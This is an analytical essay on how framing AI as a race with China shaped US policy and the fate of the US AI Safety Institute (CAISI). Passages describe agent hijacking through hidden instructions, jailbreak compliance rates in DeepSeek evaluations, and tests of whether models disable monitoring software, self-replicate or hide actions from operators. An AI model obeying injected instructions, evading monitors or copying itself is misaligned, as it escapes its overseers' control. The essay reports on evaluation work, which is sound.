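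Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe had already lost the AI race to the United States and China, said the race was far from over, and announced a plan to raise 200 billion euros. She defended the AI Act for giving Europe one set of safety rules instead of 27, then promised to cut red tape. The headline of *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) attributes that promise to Vance, though it does not appear in the transcript of his speech. The two sides were closer on bureaucracy than reports of a rebuke to Europe suggested.

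Macron and Vance disagreed about how rules affect a country's competitive position. Macron told the summit that AI needed regulation because people would otherwise distrust it and refuse to use it. On this view, good rules help a country compete. In the example of the delayed model, this would mean that some precautions don't change the chance of losing the lead, or even lower it. Vance assumed that precautions raise it. Neither side offered evidence in these speeches, and neither said much about catastrophic risks.

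About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed the summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to sign for the United States. He did not discuss the statement in his speech, so his reasons can only be inferred from his hostility to international rules. Britain also refused, and its government explained publicly that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

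Britain's explanation shows why refusing to sign the summit statement is poor evidence that a government is indifferent to danger. The statement covered access and sustainability much more than severe risks, and some people who worried about those risks were disappointed by it too. Amodei, whose company had warned about them for years, called the summit a missed opportunity.

### Executive Order 14179 and the requests that followed

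Three weeks before the Paris summit, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, declaring it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (White House, *Executive Order 14179*, 2025). The order gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. It does not mention China or any danger from AI.

The order does not address the danger, even to deny it or to argue that other goals outweigh it. Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever might be an obstacle to dominance. They were not required to ask whether a measure had made anyone safer. Some of those measures existed to gather safety evidence, so the review could end that work without anyone deciding that the evidence was worthless. The outcome for the main testing body, the AI Safety Institute, was more complicated,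 and it was not abolished.

The White House received more than 8,700 submissions when it asked for ideas for the plan, TechTarget reports. OpenAI's was unusually explicit about China. OpenAI (2025), in a letter from its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake America by 2030 and warned that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". The company cited DeepSeek as evidence, though it judged that R1 reasoned at best as well as several American models.

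State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI argued that such laws would benefit China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It proposed a federal programme in which companies could share information and have their models tested on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that OpenAI gave as its example.

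OpenAI acknowledged that frontier models worsen cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and asked the government to help companies reduce them, but it argued that keeping the lead over China mattered more than compulsory rules. Replacing those rules with a voluntary programme would also affect what the government learns. A company that expects an embarrassing result can stay out of a voluntary programme, whereas SB 1047 would have required it to test. OpenAI proposed incentives to join, including easier access to government contracts. These might have kept participation high, but they would not have helped much with a company whose next model was the worrying one.

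OpenAI applied the same premise to copyright in a separate section. It wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It added that copyright restrictions would give creators little protection anyway, since Chinese developers probably had the same data already. This is the same futility claim that was made about the risk of disaster.

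TechTarget quotes Google asking the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Google also complained that policymakers had paid disproportionate attention to the risks of AI while neglecting the harm bad rules do to innovation and national competitiveness. That comes closer to discounting the risks than anything in OpenAI's letter. But Google was saying that officials had the balance wrong, which a person can believe without thinking the risks are small.

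Anthropic accepted the race but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the aim of strengthening "America's dominance and leadership". Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reported that the company also asked for tighter export controls on chips and for government testing of models for national security threats. *Anthropic’s submission to the White House’s RFI on AI policy*, an outline of the submission, lists strengthening the AI Safety Institute among the main requests, along with new power capacity for AI equal to about 4 percent of the American grid. According to its own summary, Anthropic expected systems that matched Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. If that was right, the government had little time to learn how to test them.

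Anthropic also stood to gain commercially from its request, since export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But the request shows that a race with China is not in itself a reason for a government to stop looking for danger. A government can race and test at the same time, and if it expects a rival to steal or copy its models, it has good reason to find out what they can do.

The companies were especially ready to discuss the dangers of a Chinese model. OpenAI contended in its letter that DeepSeek's models were more likely than others to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud. After a June hearing, a member of the House asked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in writing how urgent a threat R1 posed and how Congress could encourage safety evaluations of foreign AI systems. Clark replied that Anthropic's own team had tested R1 for abilities relevant to national security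 (US Congress, 2025).

In this exchange, rivalry was creating demand for evidence about the safety of the other side's product. An evaluation that finds weak safeguards in R1 helps American companies compete, while a similar finding about an American model helps the people who want to delay it. Anyone who treats the first finding as science and the second as fearmongering is judging similar evidence by different standards.

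### How companies spread the framing

In *When the chips are down*, published in April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim argue that technology companies have used the race with China to advance a long list of policies that benefit them. One of the four also set out much of this argument in Transformer. They accept that some of the people who repeat the race framing sincerely fear China.

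The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the single greatest risk of AI was Chinese global dominance. His firm had also used this argument in its campaign against SB 1047. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. That August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

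Andreessen describes losing to China as the greatest danger of AI. A politician who accepts this can oppose every safety rule in the name of safety, and no longer has to weigh the danger of losing against the dangers of the technology itself.

Some direct evidence suggests that the framing was useful to those who used it. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America (no relation to David Sacks, who championed the argument in the White House) told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal helped get things done.

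However, a company's profit from an argument does not show that the argument is wrong, and dismissing it on those grounds would be another case of discrediting the source. Companies also did not invent the framing alone. Officials in Biden's White House spoke in the same way even when they had no audience to persuade. In background interviews with Axios, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, they acknowledged concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, then said in effect that nothing mattered except keeping China from getting there first, which is an almost pure case of outweighing. Days after R1 came out, Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" and a wake-up call (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*).

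The companies' disagreements are more informative than their motives. Nvidia, which sells chips, called export controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, while Anthropic, which buys chips, wanted stricter controls. Others cited the same race to argue for weaker copyright, bigger defence budgets or fewer state laws. If a premise supports both a policy and its opposite, the conclusion depends mostly on something else, such as a view about how much a given rule slows developers down or what the lead is for. Officials ought to examine those views, which are easy to overlook when an argument invokes China.

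According to a critique quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the actual race to AGI is mostly among companies based in the United States. An American law that binds all of these companies equally would slow them together, so none would lose its place to the others, though their lead over Chinese developers could shrink.

### The Cruz hearing and the ten-year moratorium

On May 8, 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on AI competitiveness where Altman testified. "America has to beat China in the AI race," Cruz said. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Abiri quotes all three and sees their remarks as a sign of how far both parties had accepted the framing of AI as a race with China.

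Two years after urging senators to create an agency to license the most capable models, Altman told them that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. The evidence about danger had not become more reassuring in the meantime, but the politics had changed, and perhaps so had Altman's view of how close the competition was. The condition "does not slow us down" would also exclude any rule that made a company delay a model after a bad test result, however bad the result.

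Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and set no federal safety rules in their place. Cruz took up the idea in the Senate and tied it to federal money for broadband. Supporters said that fifty sets of rules would hold back American companies and help China. They could argue this without denying that AI was dangerous.

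For a decade, the ban would have prevented states from acting on whatever tests revealed, so evaluations would have been worth little to them. Evaluations would still have had some value to Congress, which could have acted on the results or repealed the ban.

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and said afterwards that she would have voted no had she known. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so it was potentially dangerous to stop states from regulating it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors also opposed the moratorium.

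On July 1 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort after abandoning a compromise with Cruz, and Cantwell joined her. Blackburn was worried about children online and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Many others cared mainly about states' rights. The vote was a defeat for the policy, but few senators were voting on whether the race justified risking catastrophe. Cantwell's role does show that a politician can want to beat China and still refuse to give up rules to do it.

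Some members rejected the argument more directly:

- **Raja Krishnamoorthi**, the leading Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, said at its June hearing that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out until people knew it was safe. This treats the danger as a property of the system, whoever builds it.
- **Josh Hawley**, a Republican from Missouri, is as hostile to China as anyone in the Senate and had proposed cutting off AI cooperation with it. In September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme, which would look for risks including loss of control.
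- **Bernie Sanders**, an independent who sits with the Democrats, later called for international cooperation on AI regulation, at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists. The head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers like him were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

The reply to Sanders uses the race with China to discredit him, treating a call for rules as suspect because China might welcome it. Who sat next to Sanders has no bearing on whether AI systems can escape human control, but a listener who accepts the charge need not consider that question. Hawley is harder to dismiss in this way, and his bill is evidence that fear of China need not stop politicians from looking for danger.

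### The Action Plan and David Sacks

The administration published its plan on July 23, 2025. The first line, quoted in Transformer, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Much of the rest is about removing regulation and building data centres quickly. In the plan, the administration also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, which revived part of the moratorium's purpose three weeks after the Senate vote.

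The plan still included work on assessing AI risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and interpretability (the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour) among the plan's priorities. The plan acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were poorly understood, and treated this as an obstacle to using them in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

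The government therefore had a reason to fund safety research that did not depend on slowing AI development. An army cannot rely on a system that behaves unpredictably, and a country in a race needs its technology to work. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the emphasis on testing and asked for export controls and transparency standards for developers. The plan did not commit the government to any response if a test produced a bad result. It called for evidence that could improve a model or reveal a foreign threat, but said little about evidence that might justify holding back an American model.

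The opening line received more attention abroad than the research programme did. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and she heard a Chinese participant say that it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark proves little about Chinese policy, but it fits the claim that a country's choice to race affects its rival's choice.

David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, gave the most developed version of the administration's reasoning in 2025. He defined winning as "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", with the stack covering everything from chips to finished applications. He therefore preferred letting Chinese AI run on American chips to pushing China into making its own. This is a race for market share, with no point at which one side gains lasting power over the other.

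In August, Sacks wrote that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong. He said they had forecast that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave all others behind, whereas the leading models were performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Both statements are about the danger itself, and Sacks at least gave evidence. The models' similar performance in mid-2025 did count against a sudden takeoff by one company, but it had little bearing on misuse, or on a slower loss of control in which several companies' systems became capable together.

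If Sacks was right, the lead was also worth less. Losing it would do the very great harm assumed in the earlier example, 600, only if the leader gained a decisive advantage, which is doubtful without a takeoff. Losing sales of chips and software is a real but much smaller harm, so a smaller risk of disaster would justify a delay. An official may consistently believe that both the danger and the prize are modest, but has to keep watching the evidence on capabilities, because evidence of a takeoff would raise both. It is inconsistent to dismiss warnings about AGI by calling it a fantasy and then oppose rules by calling it a matter of national survival.

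In October, after Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems Anthropic was building, Sacks accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture" through fearmongering, and blamed it for the spread of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. Vance had made the same charge in general terms in Paris. It has some basis, since Anthropic had backed a California law on frontier AI that September. But the law's main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, so it would be a poor way to hurt start-ups. Sacks also has interests of his own. Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and xAI. If a stake in the outcome disqualified people from judging the danger, it would rule out both Sacks and Clark, and the danger would have to be judged from test results.

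### The December order on state laws

In early December, Congress again declined to override state AI laws. Trump then issued an executive order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on December 16. In it he wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win, its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order does not name China. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones within 90 days. States with laws on that list could lose some of their federal broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed.

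An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and OpenAI had noted in March that overriding the states would take an act of Congress. The order therefore relied on lawsuits and money, and asked advisers to draft a bill. It exempted some state laws from that bill, including child safety protections and rules on a state's own use of AI. It allowed for further exemptions but did not list catastrophic risk as one.

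In the order, Trump objected that state AI laws create fifty different regimes, that some of them force "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. The only example he named was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Like the earlier Executive Order 14179, the order does not address whether frontier models are dangerous.

The complaint about fifty state regimes is reasonable, but it would apply just as well if no other country were developing AI. It concerns who should write the rules, so a strict national law would resolve it completely. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" national law, and the order justifies that choice by the race with China. The order contains no account of how much any particular rule would reduce the American lead.

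The gap is widest for disclosure laws. California had by then adopted an AI law closer to Biden's approach than to Trump's, and New York followed later in December. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes an unresolved tension between these states and Washington. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These reports provide evidence about safety, and filing them hardly slows developers down. Trump's order nevertheless singled out laws that might compel companies to report information in violation of the First Amendment, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would replace conflicting state ones. A good national standard could produce more evidence than a few states can. But if the administration had removed the state requirements without putting anything comparable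 in their place, it would have been failing to look for evidence of danger. The race with China could not have excused that, because the state requirements did not endanger the American lead.

The administration's conduct makes it doubtful that it put an extreme value on that lead. The same week Trump signed the order, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Rendall and colleagues take the decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved like a country in a race. Sacks's theory of market share can explain the sale. But advanced chips help a Chinese developer more than a safety report filed in Sacramento does, and a government that accepted the larger risk to its lead for the sake of trade would need a special reason to reject the smaller one for the sake of safety.

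## How the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Whether the Trump administration stopped looking for evidence of danger depends largely on what it did to the US AI Safety Institute, the government's own testing body. The institute survived the change of president, but in the first half of 2025 its director left, the administration renamed it, and it stopped working on some subjects.

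### The institute under Biden

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, at the Bletchley summit. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a branch of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became the first director in February 2024. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page, reports an initial budget of $10 million and more than 280 organisations in the institute's research consortium by the end of 2024.

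Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that in March 2024 Kelly aimed to reduce the risks of AI models and promote watermarking, which helps people tell synthetic content from real. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Both agreements were voluntary, and the institute could tell a company that its model was dangerous but could not block its release.

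Late in 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results. The tests measured how much the models could help with cyberattacks and biological research, and how well they wrote software and did AI development. The institute also drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse. It published much less about loss of control, so the Trump administration did not inherit a large programme on that subject that it could close.

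### Departures and new instructions in early 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. A few days later, Vance went to Paris with a delegation that reportedly included nobody from the institute. Reports of planned dismissals at NIST unsettled the remaining staff, many of whom were recent hires with little job protection.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members of the consortium a new research agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". NIST asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and linked this to human flourishing and economic competitiveness. NIST also dropped work on tracing where digital content comes from, and assigned one working group to develop tools to expand America's global position in AI.

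The members were companies, universities and non-profit groups that could still study safety on their own. But the agreement set out their joint work with the government, and on fairness and the tracing of content, the government had chosen to look for less evidence without disputing any findings. The race with China was only part of the reason. Trump's allies objected to research on fairness because they thought it made models politically biased, and they would have objected just as much if China had no AI industry. The removal of the term "AI safety" is harder to interpret, because work on dangerous models could continue under another name, and some of it did.

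### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on June 3. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

Lutnick began his remarks by complaining that people had for too long imposed "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards", and in the next sentence that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. The two promises are consistent if Lutnick objected to national security as a reason to compel companies but accepted it as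 a subject for research. Biden's revoked order had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, to compel developers. That gives Lutnick's complaint some basis, but it doesn't apply to the institute, which had never been able to limit anyone.

His complaint also complicates the idea that governments ignore the dangers of AI because they have come to see it as a security matter. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that it escapes ordinary political rules and debate. Lutnick justified having fewer rules by accusing his predecessors of roughly that. An official can therefore resist safety measures by calling talk of security a pretext, as well as by saying that security requires speed.

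Of the six tasks, the closest to the institute's earlier work is testing AI capabilities that could threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI was to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a wording that allows for other risks. The institute had published tests on cybersecurity and biosecurity in 2024.

"Demonstrable" could be more restrictive. An agency that waits for proof that loss of control is a risk before studying it will not do the work that could provide the proof. But a small agency has to choose its subjects, and there is a case for starting with harms it can measure. Nobody had yet carried out a chemical attack with the help of a frontier model, so Lutnick presumably meant risks that a laboratory can test for. A laboratory can also test whether a model switches off the software monitoring it.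 His wording allows CAISI to study loss of control but does not assign it that work.

Two of the tasks concern foreign AI. CAISI was to assess the abilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It was also to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A backdoor is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when it receives a secret signal. Researchers who study loss of control also look for covert behaviour, such as a model hiding its actions from its operators, in American models as well as foreign ones. Lutnick told CAISI to look for covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems, although his introduction mentions threats "within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad".

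CAISI also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an awkward job for a testing body, because if CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, European officials could cite the finding to support the rules CAISI was supposed to oppose. The Safety Institute had also taken an interest in foreign markets, but Nextgov describes it as talking with allied governments about a level playing field for companies.

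Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In a second article, Carvao described a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie was right that the testing would go on, and Carvao was right that its purpose had shifted. In a presentation in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

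- supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shaping the international environment in favour of American AI
- tracking strategic competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only secure deployment clearly covers the harm that an American model could do to Americans.

### The evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models

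On September 30, 2025, CAISI published its best-known early product, an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, the company behind R1. It compared them with four leading American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The gaps in ability were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

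Two of the security tests produced especially large differences. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user did not ask for. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents running on the American models. In jailbreaking, a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

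*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes Lutnick as saying that relying on such models was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of open AI models, argued that the evaluation presented open science as something to fear, and pointed out that CAISI had presented no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. This is a good answer to anyone who took the evaluation as proof of sabotage, but it doesn't refute the security results, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions is unsafe even if its maker meant no harm.

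The jailbreaking result has a different weakness. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up each model, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computers. Someone who does so can get around the safeguards, as CAISI later acknowledged when it tested another Chinese model. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of what a determined criminal could do with an open model. It matters more for a business that offers the model to ordinary customers.

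CAISI's document also combined findings on hijacking and jailbreaking, which bear on danger, with findings on price and popularity, which bear on who is winning the market. Its propaganda test measured a fault that many buyers would care about but that has little connection to catastrophic risk. When CAISI gave a similar test to the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST reported that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7 percent when questioned in English.

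The later evaluations are more useful for measuring the American lead. In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the leading American models. NIST reports that V4 Pro scored 74 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so a private test may give a better idea of the real gap. Officials need this kind of evidence to judge how a delay would affect the American lead.

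CAISI published favorable findings about Chinese models as well as unfavorable ones, which suggests that its aim was not only to discredit them. In July it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall abilities level with those of an American model released six months earlier, and its cyber abilities level with those of one released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but it appeared harder to hijack or jailbreak than other open Chinese models.

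### Money, leadership and publication in 2026

CAISI has no legal power to make a company submit a model or delay a release. Its allocation is $10 million a year, the same as its first budget in 2024 and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

CAISI's access to models nevertheless grew. By June 2026, three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had agreed to let it test their systems before and after release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to follow Lutnick's directions. The new agreements suggest that the government wanted at least some information about American models.

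The leadership was much less stable. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman said that Fall would help ensure that "America leads the world in evaluating frontier AI models", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The spokesman was treating evaluation as a contest with other countries, which makes the race a reason to look for danger.

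The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction from Burns. At the time, the administration was in conflict with Anthropic and had designated the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If Burns lost the post because of his former employer, this was a case of discrediting the source, but the department's explanation doesn't show whether that was the reason. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run CAISI as acting director alongside his main job.

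In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order on testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, attributes the instruction to concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Lutnick had complained a year earlier that national security had served as a pretext for restricting companies, and his colleagues were now citing it as a reason to limit what the government published about those companies' models.

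Under the instruction, CAISI was still expected to evaluate models and share results with other agencies, so officials would still learn of a danger. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers, which is a sensible reason to withhold the details but a weaker reason to withhold the overall result. Without published results, outside researchers cannot check CAISI's methods, and legislators cannot tell whether a company has released a model despite a bad finding.

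Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), an open letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He appealed to the fight "to maintain American leadership in AI", and argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. Budd thus used the race as an argument for publishing safety evidence, although his examples were all about Chinese models.

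The pause was not complete either, since CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17. This suggests that officials were more willing to publish the weaknesses of a Chinese model than those of an American one. Part of the reason may be practical, since anyone can download GLM-5.2, whereas American companies show CAISI unreleased models in confidence. But the public now gets more information about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of American ones. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and ABC News wrote in November that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research.

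CAISI has continued to publish guidance. NIST's news list includes draft practices for evaluating how much AI adds to a person's abilities, open for comment until February 2027, and practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced systems. A developer can lose control of a model at those stages, before any customer has used it, so the incident guidance at least touches on loss of control, which is missing from Lutnick's list.

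Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and by then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This was a change of label, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same six tasks as Lutnick did, with "SI" in place of "AI". The tasks still name only cyber, biological and chemical risks, although people who fear losing control of AI have used the word "superintelligence" for years.

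A change in the chain of command could matter more. In October, the administration planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expected the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, because officials close to the president can act quickly on a bad test result or suppress it.

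In June the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill were enacted, a president could not abolish the centre without Congress, but could still neglect it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

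Britain had renamed its institute first. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. By itself, the announcement looks very much like Lutnick's.

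The British institute still studied loss of control. It tested whether several models could copy themselves to new computers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came out ten days after Kyle's announcement, so the institute published this work under its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The fund was about £15 million, more than CAISI's annual budget.

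The British case shows that a government can replace "safety" with "security" in an institute's name and still study the risk that its own country's systems might escape control, so the new American name proves little. CAISI's use of its small budget is stronger evidence, and it indicates that the 2025 change mostly shifted what the government examined. CAISI kept testing for cyber and biological misuse and added a large effort on Chinese models, while the government stopped looking into fairness and the origins of content. The government did not forbid work on loss of control, but it did not assign that work to CAISI or give CAISI enough money to do much beyond its assigned tasks. The 2026 pause is a separate problem because it limits who learns the results of tests that still take place.

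### The international network and the International AI Safety Report

The network of institutes that governments had agreed on in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. In December 2025 its members removed "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The United States remained a member. NIST has announced the network's list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI, and also lists joint work by CAISI and the British institute. Allies can easily cooperate on measurement because better tests help every member without committing any of them to a rule.

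The United States supported the first *International AI Safety Report*, which experts prepared largely while Biden was president, but declined to support the second. *Time* reported this in February 2026, and Bengio confirmed it. American researchers still contributed to the second report. The government's motive is uncertain and may have had little to do with AI, since the administration was withdrawing from international bodies at the time, including the World Health Organization.

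Fear of losing the lead would be a poor explanation for not endorsing the report, because the report recommends no policies and endorsing it would not have delayed any American model. American officials can still read it, but they gave up their government's formal say in what it examines, while China kept its own.

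## The argument that safety must wait until the race is won

Officials and companies who cited China in 2025 seldom explained step by step why winning should come before safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had done so in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, which makes his case harder to answer than the usual remark that China will not wait.

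### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Aschenbrenner begins with the military value of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. He expects it to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a few months might be enough if progress is fast enough.

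Aschenbrenner then argues that the lead makes safety possible. Controlling systems smarter than their makers will be hard, and developers may have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their computing power from capability to safety research. A country two months ahead would be overtaken by its rival during the pause, but one two years ahead would have time for it, which he calls the ability to "cash in" parts of the lead. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

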